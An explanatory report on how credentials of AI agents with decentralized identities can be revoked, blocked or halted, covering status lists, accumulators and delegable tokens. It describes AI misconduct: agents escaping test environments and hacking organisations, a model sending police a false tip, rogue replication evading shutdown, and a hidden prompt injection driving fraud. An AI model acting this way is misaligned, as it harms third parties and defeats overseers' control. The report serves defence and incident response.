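# Revoking or halting a misbehaving AI agent when no central authority issues its identity

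## What it means to revoke, block or halt an agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and acts over many steps, using tools. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, and some agents now deal with strangers on the open internet. These agents need a way to show that they are the same party from one message to the next. Usually a company supplies this identity as an account, which the company can close. But an agent, or the person who starts it, can also create an identity from a cryptographic key, list it in a public directory and begin trading without anyone's permission.

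When such an agent does harm, people can revoke its credentials (declare them invalid), block it (refuse to deal with it) or halt it (stop its program from running), but no central authority can cancel it. Different people control these actions, and none of the actions removes the agent completely.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services.

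These parts may be in different places. The model often runs on its developer's computers, while the harness sends it requests from another server. An agent that does business also has keys for signing messages, accounts at the services it uses and perhaps a wallet. It may start sub-agents to do parts of the task, and these can have their own memories and credentials, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Shutting down the harness stops the planning, but the keys still work, any wallet still holds its money, and sub-agents on other machines may keep running.

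An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and who answers for it. Its operator runs the software and can stop it. The two are often the same, but Saucier's *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper from an industry group for decentralized identity, describes a procurement agent whose identity belongs to a company while one department runs the software. In such a company, the employee who can end the program and the employee who can withdraw its identity may not know each other.

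### Identity without an issuer

External authorities issue most identifiers. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) gives telephone numbers, email addresses and passport numbers as examples, and notes that the same authorities decide when to revoke them. A company that gives an agent an account can delete the account, and the agent then loses its standing wherever it depended on that login. Saucier criticizes such accounts because each "remains owned by the platform that issued it", so the agent cannot carry its identity elsewhere. The same dependence helps anyone trying to stop the agent.

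A decentralized identifier, or DID, removes that dependence. It typically starts with a key pair. The holder signs with the private key, which stays secret, and can give anyone the public key to check the signatures. The DID itself is a string with three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and an identifier specific to that method. In did:key, a simple method that the W3C Credentials Community Group specifies, the last part is the encoded public key. No registry stores a did:key DID, so nobody, including its owner, can update or deactivate it.

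Other methods record the DID in a shared database, often a blockchain, together with a document that lists its current keys. The holder can then replace a key without a certificate authority or any other issuer, which *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents as an advantage for agents. The standard by Sporny and colleagues also allows "autonomous software" to control a DID, and lets one party hold as many DIDs as it needs. Both permissions have honest uses, such as keeping separate dealings private, but they also let an agent whose identity is no longer trusted create another.

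A DID alone proves only that the same key signed two messages. A stranger who wants to know more relies on verifiable credentials, which are signed statements by an issuer about the holder of an identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives regulators and model auditors as examples of issuers, but anyone with a key can sign such a statement. Each verifier (the service or agent that checks a credential before accepting an action) decides whose signatures to accept. An issuer that revokes a credential therefore withdraws only its own statement, leaving the DID and other issuers' statements in place.

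Agents also need registries to find each other. The best-known open one follows ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted *ERC-8004* in August 2025 to give every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a listing is a transferable token whose owner controls the entry. The token points to a file that can name the agent's DID, its wallets and the addresses where it offers services. Registering an agent takes a call to the registry's program and needs no approval. Nobody can delete the pointers on the chain, and *ERC-8004* lists this as a protection for the audit trail.

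The registry went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 listings on three blockchains by 13 May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports 386,665 across 29 networks. Most of these are not working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of listings, depending on the chain, had a valid file with at least one service address. The number of agents that anyone might have to stop is therefore probably far smaller than the registries suggest. Registration is still open enough that a single Ethereum transaction created 182 of the listings Xiong and colleagues counted.

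### A purchasing agent that turns to fraud

Consider an agent that buys electronic parts for a small company. It created its own DID and has a listing in a blockchain registry. It carries one business credential, renewed daily, in which a verification firm states that the agent buys for a registered company. Each of its 50 sub-agents has an access token that lasts one hour and makes two calls a second to sellers' services. The software runs on a rented server and reaches a commercial AI model through the provider's interface. The agent's wallet holds a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar, and some ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency.

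An agent might begin placing fraudulent orders because of a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's web page, a stolen key or its owner's plan. A seller looking at a single order cannot tell which.

The effect of delay is easier to calculate. Suppose that sellers accept any token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked. Tokens issued just before the alarm then remain valid for another hour. In that time, fifty sub-agents each making two calls a second can make 360,000 calls, many of which could be orders. The business credential might remain valid for almost a full day. The revocation window is the time between the decision to revoke and the last action that any verifier still accepts. For these sellers, the expiry times determine its length, however fast the issuer reacts.

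### Revoking, blocking and halting

| Act | Who can do it to the purchasing agent | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke | The firm behind the business credential; whoever issued the sub-agents' tokens | The running program, the DID, the wallet, orders already submitted, and any seller that does not check |
| Block | Each seller, marketplace or other verifier, for its own service | The running program, its dealings with everyone else, and any new identity it creates |
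| Halt | The operator; the hosting company and the model provider can also cut off what the program needs | Copies and sub-agents elsewhere, queued orders, unexpired credentials, and the wallet |

Revoking an agent's credentials and halting the agent depend on different people's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal infrastructure for agents, compares revocation to the way a principal ends an agency relationship at common law. Under its proposal, revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, largely without the agent's cooperation. This is a considerable advantage over halting, which may require someone to intervene on each sub-agent separately. But revocation needs verifiers to cooperate, because an agent with revoked credentials can keep running and trading with anyone who doesn't check them.

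Revocation also does not undo actions an agent has already started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that once a service has received a request, revoking the sender's credential does not cancel it, and only the service carrying it out can prevent the effect. Revocation would stop the purchasing agent from retrying an order but would not show whether the first attempt went through.

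Blocking is the easiest of these acts because a seller can do it alone, without proof that a credential is bad. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid token does not establish authority for a particular request, so a seller has good reason to check more than the agent's credential. But a block has limited reach. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, the organisers eventually banned an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model after it had spread invented information for months. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but note that it came after the damage and covered only that platform.

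Halting an agent can fail to stop actions it has already started, even when its access is also revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which a task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees the local process exit. All of these observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Similarly, a fraudulent order placed by the purchasing agent could ship after the program has stopped. Anyone who has kept a copy of the software and its keys could also restart the program.

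### How far anyone's authority reaches

An organisation has far more power over agents it runs than over those it meets on the internet. Reid and colleagues build their framework on this difference, sorting deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system, so it can revoke, block and halt on its own authority. It may also be able to act quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware design can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. Even so, a sub-agent can keep running unnoticed after its supervisor has been shut down. Reid and colleagues suggest passing shutdown signals from each agent to its sub-agents, with time limits to catch any that miss the signal.

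Under *federated governance*, several organisations place agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. Each can halt only its own agents, and a withdrawal of authority can arrive too late. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 mid-negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company cannot simply cancel a deal with another organisation, but it can use the marketplace's dispute process.

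*Open environments* have no such fallback. The purchasing agent trades here, where agents meet unknown counterparties through public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Reid and colleagues find that no party has the authority to make everyone use a common identity scheme or to enforce a shutdown across the population. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

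Without a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to tell them all that it has been revoked. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. They also see no way to coordinate a halt across platforms, and they doubt that an operator who triggered one would be legally protected for the interruption.

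Their conclusion comes from a review of research and conversations with industry, not from attempts to stop live agents. It also concerns arrangements that would work across a whole population of agents, which is harder than stopping one. The purchasing agent's server belongs to a hosting company and its model to a provider, and a court might be able to compel either company to cut the agent off. Operators differ in how much they depend on such outside companies.

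### With an operator, without one, or against one

The easiest case is one with a *cooperative operator*. The company that runs the purchasing agent hears about the fraud, ends the program, asks the verification firm to revoke the credential and warns the sellers. The main difficulty is stopping everything, because the company has to know where all 50 sub-agents are running and what they have left in other people's queues.

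If the operator is *absent or unwilling*, outsiders have to stop the agent. The company may have folded with months of server rent already paid, or it may be the fraudster. The verification firm, the sellers, the hosting company, the model provider and the stablecoin's issuer each control one part of the agent. None of them sees the whole, and some may not know that the others exist.

An agent may also have no operator. A self-sovereign agent holds its own keys and money and pays for its own computing, so no single party can shut it down. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger, rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. They place this at the edge of what the organisation deploying an agent can address. They suggest controls such as caps on spending and on the number of copies, which help only if someone sets them beforehand. The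 law is also hard to apply because it requires a principal who bears obligations, and an agent may lack one by design or have outlived it.

A seller can't easily tell a purchasing agent with a silent operator from one with no operator, because in both cases orders keep arriving and nobody answers complaints. One difference is who can pay for the server. If an agent with no operator pays its own server rent, whoever can freeze its wallet may also be able to stop the server when the next payment is due. An operator who doesn't want the agent stopped can pay from another account.

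## Finding out which agent acted and who answers for it

A seller that receives a fraudulent order can refuse it at once. To do more, someone has to connect the order to an identity, the identity to a running program, and the program to a principal. The seller has the signed order, but the hosting company knows who rents the server, and the verification firm has a file on the company behind the agent.

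### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on an order | Someone with the private key signed exactly this message | Whether the agent, its owner or a thief used the key |
| Server logs | What the program received and sent, and when | Whether the log is complete, since whoever runs the server can usually alter it |
| Network address | Which hosting company or internet provider the request came through | Who was using the machine, and whether it was only relaying someone else's traffic |
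| Payment trail | Which wallet or account paid, and often where its money came from | Who controls a wallet, unless a bank or exchange has checked that customer's identity |
| Registry entry | Which wallet owns the listing, and what its owners have published there | Who is behind the wallet, and whether the published details are true |

A signature is the best evidence that a particular identity was involved. The seller should keep a copy of the agent's DID document with the order, because the holder may later replace the key needed to check the signature. But the signature is equally valid whether the agent misbehaved or a thief used a copy of its key.

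Other records can sometimes show whether the agent placed the orders or someone else used its key. If the fraudulent orders came from the purchasing agent's rented server, and the model provider's logs show a request from the agent's account just before each one, the agent probably placed them itself. If they came from another address and the provider has no matching requests, someone has probably copied the key. An intruder on the rented server would be harder to spot, because the orders would come from the agent's usual address.

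If the agent did place the orders, investigators need to know what the model had just read. If it read a supplier's page with a hidden instruction minutes before the first bad order, that suggests an outsider manipulated the agent. Finding no such page makes the owner only slightly more suspicious, because the owner runs the harness and could have edited its log. The model provider's copy is better evidence, if the provider has kept one.

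Tracing the program to a principal usually requires a company's customer records. The hosting company can look up who was renting the server at the time, and the model provider can look up the account holder. Either name could belong to a reseller, or to someone whose card a fraudster stole. The seller usually can't see these records without help from the police or a court.

### Naming a principal in advance

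Much of this work is unnecessary if the agent's identity already points to someone who answers for it. One approach is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force. An agent signs each request it sends to a website, and its operator publishes the matching public key at a web domain. The site fetches the key and checks the signature, which shows which domain's owner vouches for the agent, and so where to complain. That owner may still be hard to find, because anyone can register a domain cheaply and some people give false details.

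The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify organisations, each tied to a public record of the organisation's legal name and address. A newer version, the vLEI, puts the code in a verifiable credential. An organisation that holds one can issue credentials to the people who act for it, naming each person and their role. If one of those people signs a credential for an agent, a seller can follow the signatures from the agent to a named employee and then to the company. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance (the industry group behind passkeys) and others are building such checks for agents, as well as ways for humans to approve agents' actions.

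These credentials show who accepted responsibility for an agent, but not who caused a particular act. If someone steals the purchasing agent's key, the employee named in the agent's credential is a victim, but is still the right person to call first.

Many agents will have no such credential. GLEIF issues its codes to organisations and people acting in business, so someone who runs an agent for private purposes cannot get one. A fraudster can decline to name a principal, or name a shell company. A genuine company may dissolve, leaving a credential that no longer identifies anyone who can answer for the agent. Sellers could insist on a named principal, but agents can trade without one as long as enough sellers accept a DID alone.

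When a platform records who owns each agent, a large number of agents can turn out to belong to a small number of people. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The security firm Wiz found that its more than 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A responder who reaches one owner might be able to stop dozens of agents. Easy registration also lets one person pose as many. But Wiz could count the owners only because Moltbook's database linked each agent to one. An open blockchain registry links a listing to a wallet, and one person can hold any number of wallets.

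### How long it takes to notice

The search for the agent and whoever answers for it starts only when somebody notices the harm. In several incidents in 2026, noticing it took months, even though the operator was a large AI company with extensive records of what its models had done.

On 18 July, Anthropic was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model used the site's form to say that it might have information about an unsolved killing. The model claimed to recall "someone matching the description", although the site had given no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

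The Philadelphia police treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the tip public on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it.

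An operator can also have the evidence and overlook it. By the end of July, Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

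People cannot read that much text. Chris Painter, president of METR, which tests AI models, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models being tested (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

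Delays like these are much longer than the expiry times of the purchasing agent's tokens and credential. Those limits help only once someone has decided to revoke, and the agent could have been placing bad orders for weeks by then. Anthropic also chose to report on its own models, which a fraudulent owner would not do. The sellers would have to find the pattern themselves, probably by comparing orders with each other.

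### What the US guidance asks of operators and victims

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to that summer's incidents with voluntary guidance. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites, including the AI platform Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

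The agencies ask operators to prepare for incidents in advance. An operator should give each agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to block or terminate it quickly. It should also run drills and give outsiders a way to report harm. During an incident, it should preserve evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and check that containment works before restarting the agent. Afterwards, it should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives who have been informed of the risks to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

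The guidance includes no comparable steps for victims, who benefit only if the operator follows it, for example by opening the reporting channel. In the December opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism seems especially fair for open environments, because a seller can't use an operator's reporting channel without knowing who the operator is.

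The definition of an incident is also narrow. The agencies count only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take, and they treat an agent that follows a malicious hidden instruction as "instructed". The purchasing agent's fraud would therefore not count, whether the explanation was the hidden instruction, the owner's plan or the stolen key, since with a stolen key the agent did nothing. An agent that began making unauthorised purchases unprompted would count.

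Organisations facing deliberate attackers have separate advice. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, describes a CISA alert of 30 November about attackers who use AI hacking tools, and an FBI programme, publicised the next day, that aims to speed up the reporting of intrusions. How companies should divide the work is less settled, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

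### Warning, suspending or revoking

Responders often have to act before they know who is responsible. An exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, gives some idea of how much this matters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which a total of 50 officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it.

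The players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

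A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. They had to judge what the agents were trying to do and how anyone might communicate with them. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. These were two-hour discussions of an invented crisis, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do. But the players had good reason to ask for a reliable way to identify an agent's origin or owner.

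They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. For a single agent, suspending its credential can serve the same purpose. Under the W3C's status-list standard for verifiable credentials, suspension is reversible and revocation is permanent, so an issuer can suspend a credential first and investigate afterwards.

Warning the operator takes the least evidence. A credible complaint and a working contact address are enough, and an honest operator may know at once what went wrong. But a warning gives a dishonest operator time to move money or copy the agent elsewhere.

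Before suspending a credential, the issuer should have evidence that the identity is involved and that the harm is continuing. It doesn't need to know what caused the harm, but it does need some idea of how far the problem extends, because a mistaken suspension interrupts an honest business. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that don't understand the scope of an incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

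Revoking a credential requires evidence that it should never be valid again. Proof that someone has copied the key is enough, even if nobody knows who, because the issuer can give an innocent company a new credential for a new key. Refusing the company a replacement is much more serious and requires evidence against the company itself.

Suppose three sellers send the purchasing agent's verification firm signed orders that turn out to be fraudulent. The firm can check the signatures in minutes, and valid signatures justify a suspension. If it gave the company half an hour to reply before acting, the sub-agents could make another 180,000 calls, so it would do better to suspend the credential and warn the company at the same time. If the company then finds a hidden instruction and fixes the agent, the firm can lift the suspension. If the logs contain evidence of a copied key, the firm should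 revoke the credential and issue another. If nobody replies, the credential will expire within a day, and the firm can decline to renew it without finding out who was to blame.

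## Revoking credentials when anyone can issue them

A party can revoke only what it issued. The verification firm can revoke the purchasing agent's business credential but not its DID, and a seller that has lost money to the agent can't revoke either.

An issuer can share the power to revoke its credentials. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), the W3C's standard for publishing the status of credentials, allows one organisation to issue a credential and another to run the list that shows whether it is still valid. A small verification firm could leave its list with a company that answers complaints at night. The credential has to point to that list from the start, and sellers have to trust both organisations.

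| What the purchasing agent holds | Who can withdraw it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Business credential, renewed daily | The verification firm, or whoever runs its status list | Sellers that check stop treating the agent as a registered company's buyer |
| Sub-agents' hourly access tokens | Whoever issued them, such as a marketplace or the company itself | Services that check refuse the sub-agents' calls |
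| DID and signing key | Whoever holds the key that controls the DID: the company, the agent or a thief | Sellers that look up the DID stop accepting new signatures |
| Access key for the AI model | The model provider | The agent can't use that model to plan |
| Wallet key | Nobody, because nobody issued it | None |

### Replacing or deactivating the agent's own key

A DID's controller is whoever can change its DID document, usually by signing the change with a particular key. The controller can rotate a key (add a new one and retire the old), revoke a key so that new signatures made with it no longer count, or deactivate the whole DID.

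Outsiders can't update or disable an agent's decentralized identifier (DID) because they don't have the private key. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that registers agents' DIDs on a blockchain. Its update procedure takes a proposed change and a private key, and it fails unless the current DID document lists the matching public key. A complaint or court order can't replace the key. Sporny and colleagues designed DIDs so that no third party could disable one without its controller's consent.

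How well a DID resists interference by outsiders depends on its method. A web-hosted DID, such as one using did:web, is a file at a web domain. In *Decentralized Identity*, a comparison of ten methods, Nelson explains that the controller ends such a DID by deleting the file or making it unreachable. A hosting company can also end it by taking the file offline, so did:web gives outsiders some power that other methods deny them.

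The controller of a ledger-based DID revokes a key by sending a signed transaction. In Nelson's comparison, a did:indy controller publishes a new document that marks the key as revoked, while a did:sov controller replaces the key with an empty value. The did:sov change is irreversible because no key remains to sign another change.

Nobody can change a DID derived purely from a key, such as a did:key identifier, so if a thief copies the key, the owner can't stop the thief from using it. The W3C Credentials Community Group therefore strongly discourages using did:key for dealings that last weeks or months. A DID includes the name of its method, so a seller could refuse large orders from agents that use did:key.

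Suppose the purchasing agent's DID is on a ledger and a thief has copied its key. If the same key controls the DID, the thief can replace the key as easily as the company can, and whoever acts first locks the other out. The company could have prevented this by using a separate key to control the DID and storing it away from the agent's server. It could also have given control to someone else. W3C's *Controlled Identifiers v1.0* describes a guardian who manages the document on another party's behalf.

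Before accepting a large order, a seller might ask the agent to name a guardian, such as the verification firm. The guardian could then deactivate the agent's DID if its owner disappeared. A fraudulent owner would probably refuse, or create a different DID for sellers that don't ask.

Revoking a key doesn't cancel signatures already made with it. W3C treats them as still binding if a verifier can establish when the holder signed and which keys were valid at that moment. Without proof of the signing time, someone who finds a revoked key could sign an order and backdate it. A seller should therefore go by the time it received an order, not the date on it. It should also look up the DID again, because an old copy of the DID document may still list the revoked key.

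### How verifiers learn that a credential is dead

Issuers can use six main methods to tell sellers that a credential is no longer valid. If a seller can't complete its check, it can accept the credential anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

| Method | What the issuer publishes | What the verifier fetches | Who must stay online | Privacy lost | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
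| Expiry without renewal | Nothing | Nothing | The issuer, whenever a renewal is due | The issuer knows which agents are still active | Honest agents lose their credentials during an outage |
| Bitstring Status List | A signed list with at least one bit per credential | The whole list | A server that holds the list | The server may see who downloads the list, but not which credential they check | The verifier gets an error and chooses whether to accept |
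| Token Status List | A similar list for compact tokens | The whole list | A server that holds the list | As for the Bitstring Status List | The verifier chooses whether to accept |
| Accumulator | One short value that represents all valid credentials | That value; the agent supplies a proof | The publisher of the value, and a source of new proofs for agents | Very little, if the proof hides which credential it concerns | Verifiers refuse honest agents whose proofs are out of date |
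| On-chain status record | An entry on a blockchain | The entry, through a computer connected to the blockchain | The blockchain and that computer | Anyone can see the entry, and the computer's owner can see who looks it up | The verifier chooses whether to accept |
| Shared Signals | A message to each subscriber | Nothing, if the issuer pushes the message | The issuer and its subscribers | The issuer knows who subscribes, and subscribers learn about agents' problems | A subscriber that misses the message may keep accepting the credential |

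Expiry is the simplest method, because the verification firm only has to decline the next renewal. A shorter credential lifetime limits the harm but makes everyone more dependent on the issuer. A firm with a million agents would sign about 12 credentials a second if it renewed them daily, and about 3,300 a second if it renewed them every five minutes. Computers can handle that, but with five-minute credentials, a ten-minute outage would leave every agent without a valid credential.

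### Status lists

A status list lets an issuer revoke a credential before it expires. When the verification firm issues a credential under the Bitstring Status List standard, it includes the web address of a list and a randomly chosen position on it. The bit at that position starts as 0. To revoke the credential, the firm changes the bit to 1, signs the new list and publishes it. A seller downloads the list, checks the signature and reads the bit.

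At one bit per credential, a list covering a million credentials is 125 kB before compression. A seller that downloaded it every five minutes would use 36 MB a day. Compression usually makes the list much smaller because most of the bits are zeros. In an example from Longley and colleagues, a list of 131,072 entries with very few revocations shrinks from 16 kB to 135 bytes. A firm that wants to suspend credentials as well as revoke them can publish a second list, which doubles the uncompressed size to 250 kB.

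The large list also protects privacy. If each credential had its own status page, the verification firm could see every seller that checked the purchasing agent, and so learn who its suppliers were. With a shared list, the firm sees at most that a seller downloaded it. The standard sets a default minimum of 131,072 entries for this reason, although a long list gives little privacy if the firm has only a few customers. A dishonest issuer could still track agents by giving each one a separate list.

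This privacy means the firm can't warn sellers individually when an agent turns to fraud, because it doesn't know which ones have accepted the credential. But anyone who has seen the credential knows which bit to read, so sellers can check again before they ship.

Sellers may also be reading an old list. The standard recommends that they keep a copy, and the issuer can set a time-to-live (TTL), after which they should fetch a new one. An agent can also give the seller a signed copy of the list, so the seller doesn't have to contact the server. But a fraudulent agent would choose a copy from before its revocation, and the signature on that copy would still be genuine. A seller that doubts an agent should download the list from the server.

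If the revocation list download fails, the standard calls for an error but doesn't specify whether the seller should go ahead with the order. Going ahead lets a revoked agent keep buying whenever the list is unreachable, but refusing means that an outage at the list's server blocks every honest agent whose status is on the list. A seller could reasonably accept small orders and hold large ones until the check succeeds.

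The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft *Token Status List* (2024) applies a similar design to the compact tokens common in web logins, and is intended for lists of thousands or millions of tokens. Software already supports later drafts. walt.id's credential wallet documentation, *Credential Status & Revocation*, covers draft 21 and notes that a 1 on such a list means invalid, but not necessarily permanently. Even when the list shows that a credential is valid, the seller still has to decide whether to trust its issuer.

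Status lists are less convenient for tokens that expire quickly. The purchasing agent's 50 sub-agents use 1,200 one-hour tokens a day, and each token would need its own position on the list. Revoking a token is worthwhile only if sellers refresh their copies of the list several times an hour.

### Accumulators and blockchain records

An accumulator replaces the list with one number that represents every valid credential. In one common design, the issuer gives each credential a prime number. With three credentials, it publishes

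A = g^(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) mod N

where g is a public number and N is the product of two large primes that the issuer keeps secret. ("mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N.) The agent whose credential has the prime p₁ holds a proof called a witness, w = g^(p₂ × p₃) mod N. The seller raises w to the power p₁ and checks that the remainder is A.

To revoke this agent's credential, the issuer leaves out p₁ and publishes a new value, g^(p₂ × p₃) mod N. The agent would now need a number whose p₁-th power gives the new value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one without the secret primes. But every revocation also invalidates the other agents' witnesses, so those agents need new ones.

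With an accumulator, the seller has very little to download, and an agent can combine its witness with a zero-knowledge proof to show that its credential is valid without revealing which one it is. That privacy would help someone proving their age at a bar, but the purchasing agent gains little from it because it shows every seller the same DID anyway. The IETF draft also notes that accumulators are hard to use at large scale, so a status list is probably better for most commercial agents.

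An issuer can instead record the status on a blockchain. The issuer sends a transaction that marks the credential as revoked, and a seller reads the record through its own computer or a commercial service. IOTA, a distributed-ledger project, specifies a revocation bitmap that works with its DIDs. On an Ethereum test network, Xu and colleagues found that their identity system responded within seconds and that fees stayed below one dollar. They measured credential issuance, but changing a status is a similarly small operation and would probably cost about as much.

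A blockchain record doesn't depend on the issuer's server, so if the verification firm went bankrupt, sellers could still read the last status it had recorded. They might wrongly assume that someone was still watching the agent. But nobody could revoke anything unless the firm had given another party that power. The record is also public and hard to erase, so a mistaken revocation could count against an honest company for years.

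### Sending alerts to sellers

Sellers have to keep checking status lists and blockchain records for revocations. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a system for sending security alerts called the Shared Signals Framework. It lets an identity provider (a service that manages accounts and logins) tell connected services almost immediately that it has withdrawn an agent's access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the foundation, also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a provider directly instruct a service to end an account's session.

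These tools work best inside a company or among established partners. South recommends that a company revoke a compromised agent's credentials, delete its identity from the central directory, and alert every connected service. If the company only revokes the credentials, the agent's registration and permissions may remain, and someone could use them later.

The purchasing agent has no central directory that could start this process. The verification firm could send alerts about the credential it issued, but only to sellers that had already subscribed. A seller meeting the agent for the first time would have received no alert, so it would need to check a status list. So would a subscriber whose server was down when the alert went out.

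### Tokens that an agent can pass on offline

The purchasing agent may want to give a sub-agent only part of its authority, such as permission to buy capacitors for up to $500. It can use a standard called OAuth Token Exchange to ask the server that issued its token for a narrower one. The server has a record of every token and can revoke them easily, but each request takes time.

Some tokens let the agent add the restrictions itself, without contacting anyone. One type, called a macaroon, relies on a function known as HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. The process has three steps:

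1. The issuer uses its secret key K to compute a code for the original token: c₀ = HMAC(K, token).
2. The agent uses that code as the key for its first restriction: c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "capacitors only").
3. It adds the spending limit in the same way, c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "up to $500"), and gives the sub-agent only c₂ and the text of the token and its restrictions.

The sub-agent can add further restrictions but can't remove one, because it can't compute c₁ from c₂. A service that knows K checks the token by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Biscuits, a newer type of token, achieve much the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check them without the issuer's secret.

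Revocation is hard because the issuer may not know that these narrower tokens exist. The sub-agent could pass one to an agent at another company, which could pass it on again. If the user then withdraws the first agent's access, South finds no clear way to notify everyone further down the chain immediately. In October 2025, the white paper called revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

The narrower tokens can still be revoked, however. A macaroon keeps the original token's identifier after an agent restricts it, so a service that looks up that identifier can refuse the original and every token derived from it at once. But the service has to go online to do this, which these tokens were supposed to make unnecessary. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider it "extremely hard or even impossible"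 to revoke a token that services check entirely offline. They think the delay of an online check is usually worth accepting.

They also outline ways to avoid relying on one central service. Tokens could expire after about five minutes, or carry a witness for an accumulator. Each token could also refer to the token it came from, so that a service could check every link back to the user. The user could then cut off one sub-agent and every agent it had passed authority to, without stopping the rest. Longer chains would take longer to check. Five links at 50 milliseconds each would add a quarter of a second to every call.

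South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, which caps the harm even if the revocation arrives late. If each of the purchasing agent's 50 sub-agents had a token for 100 calls, they could make 5,000 calls after the alarm, compared with 360,000 under the one-hour limit. But someone has to count each token's uses across all sellers. If the same tokens worked at ten sellers that didn't share their counts, the sub-agents could make 50,000 calls.

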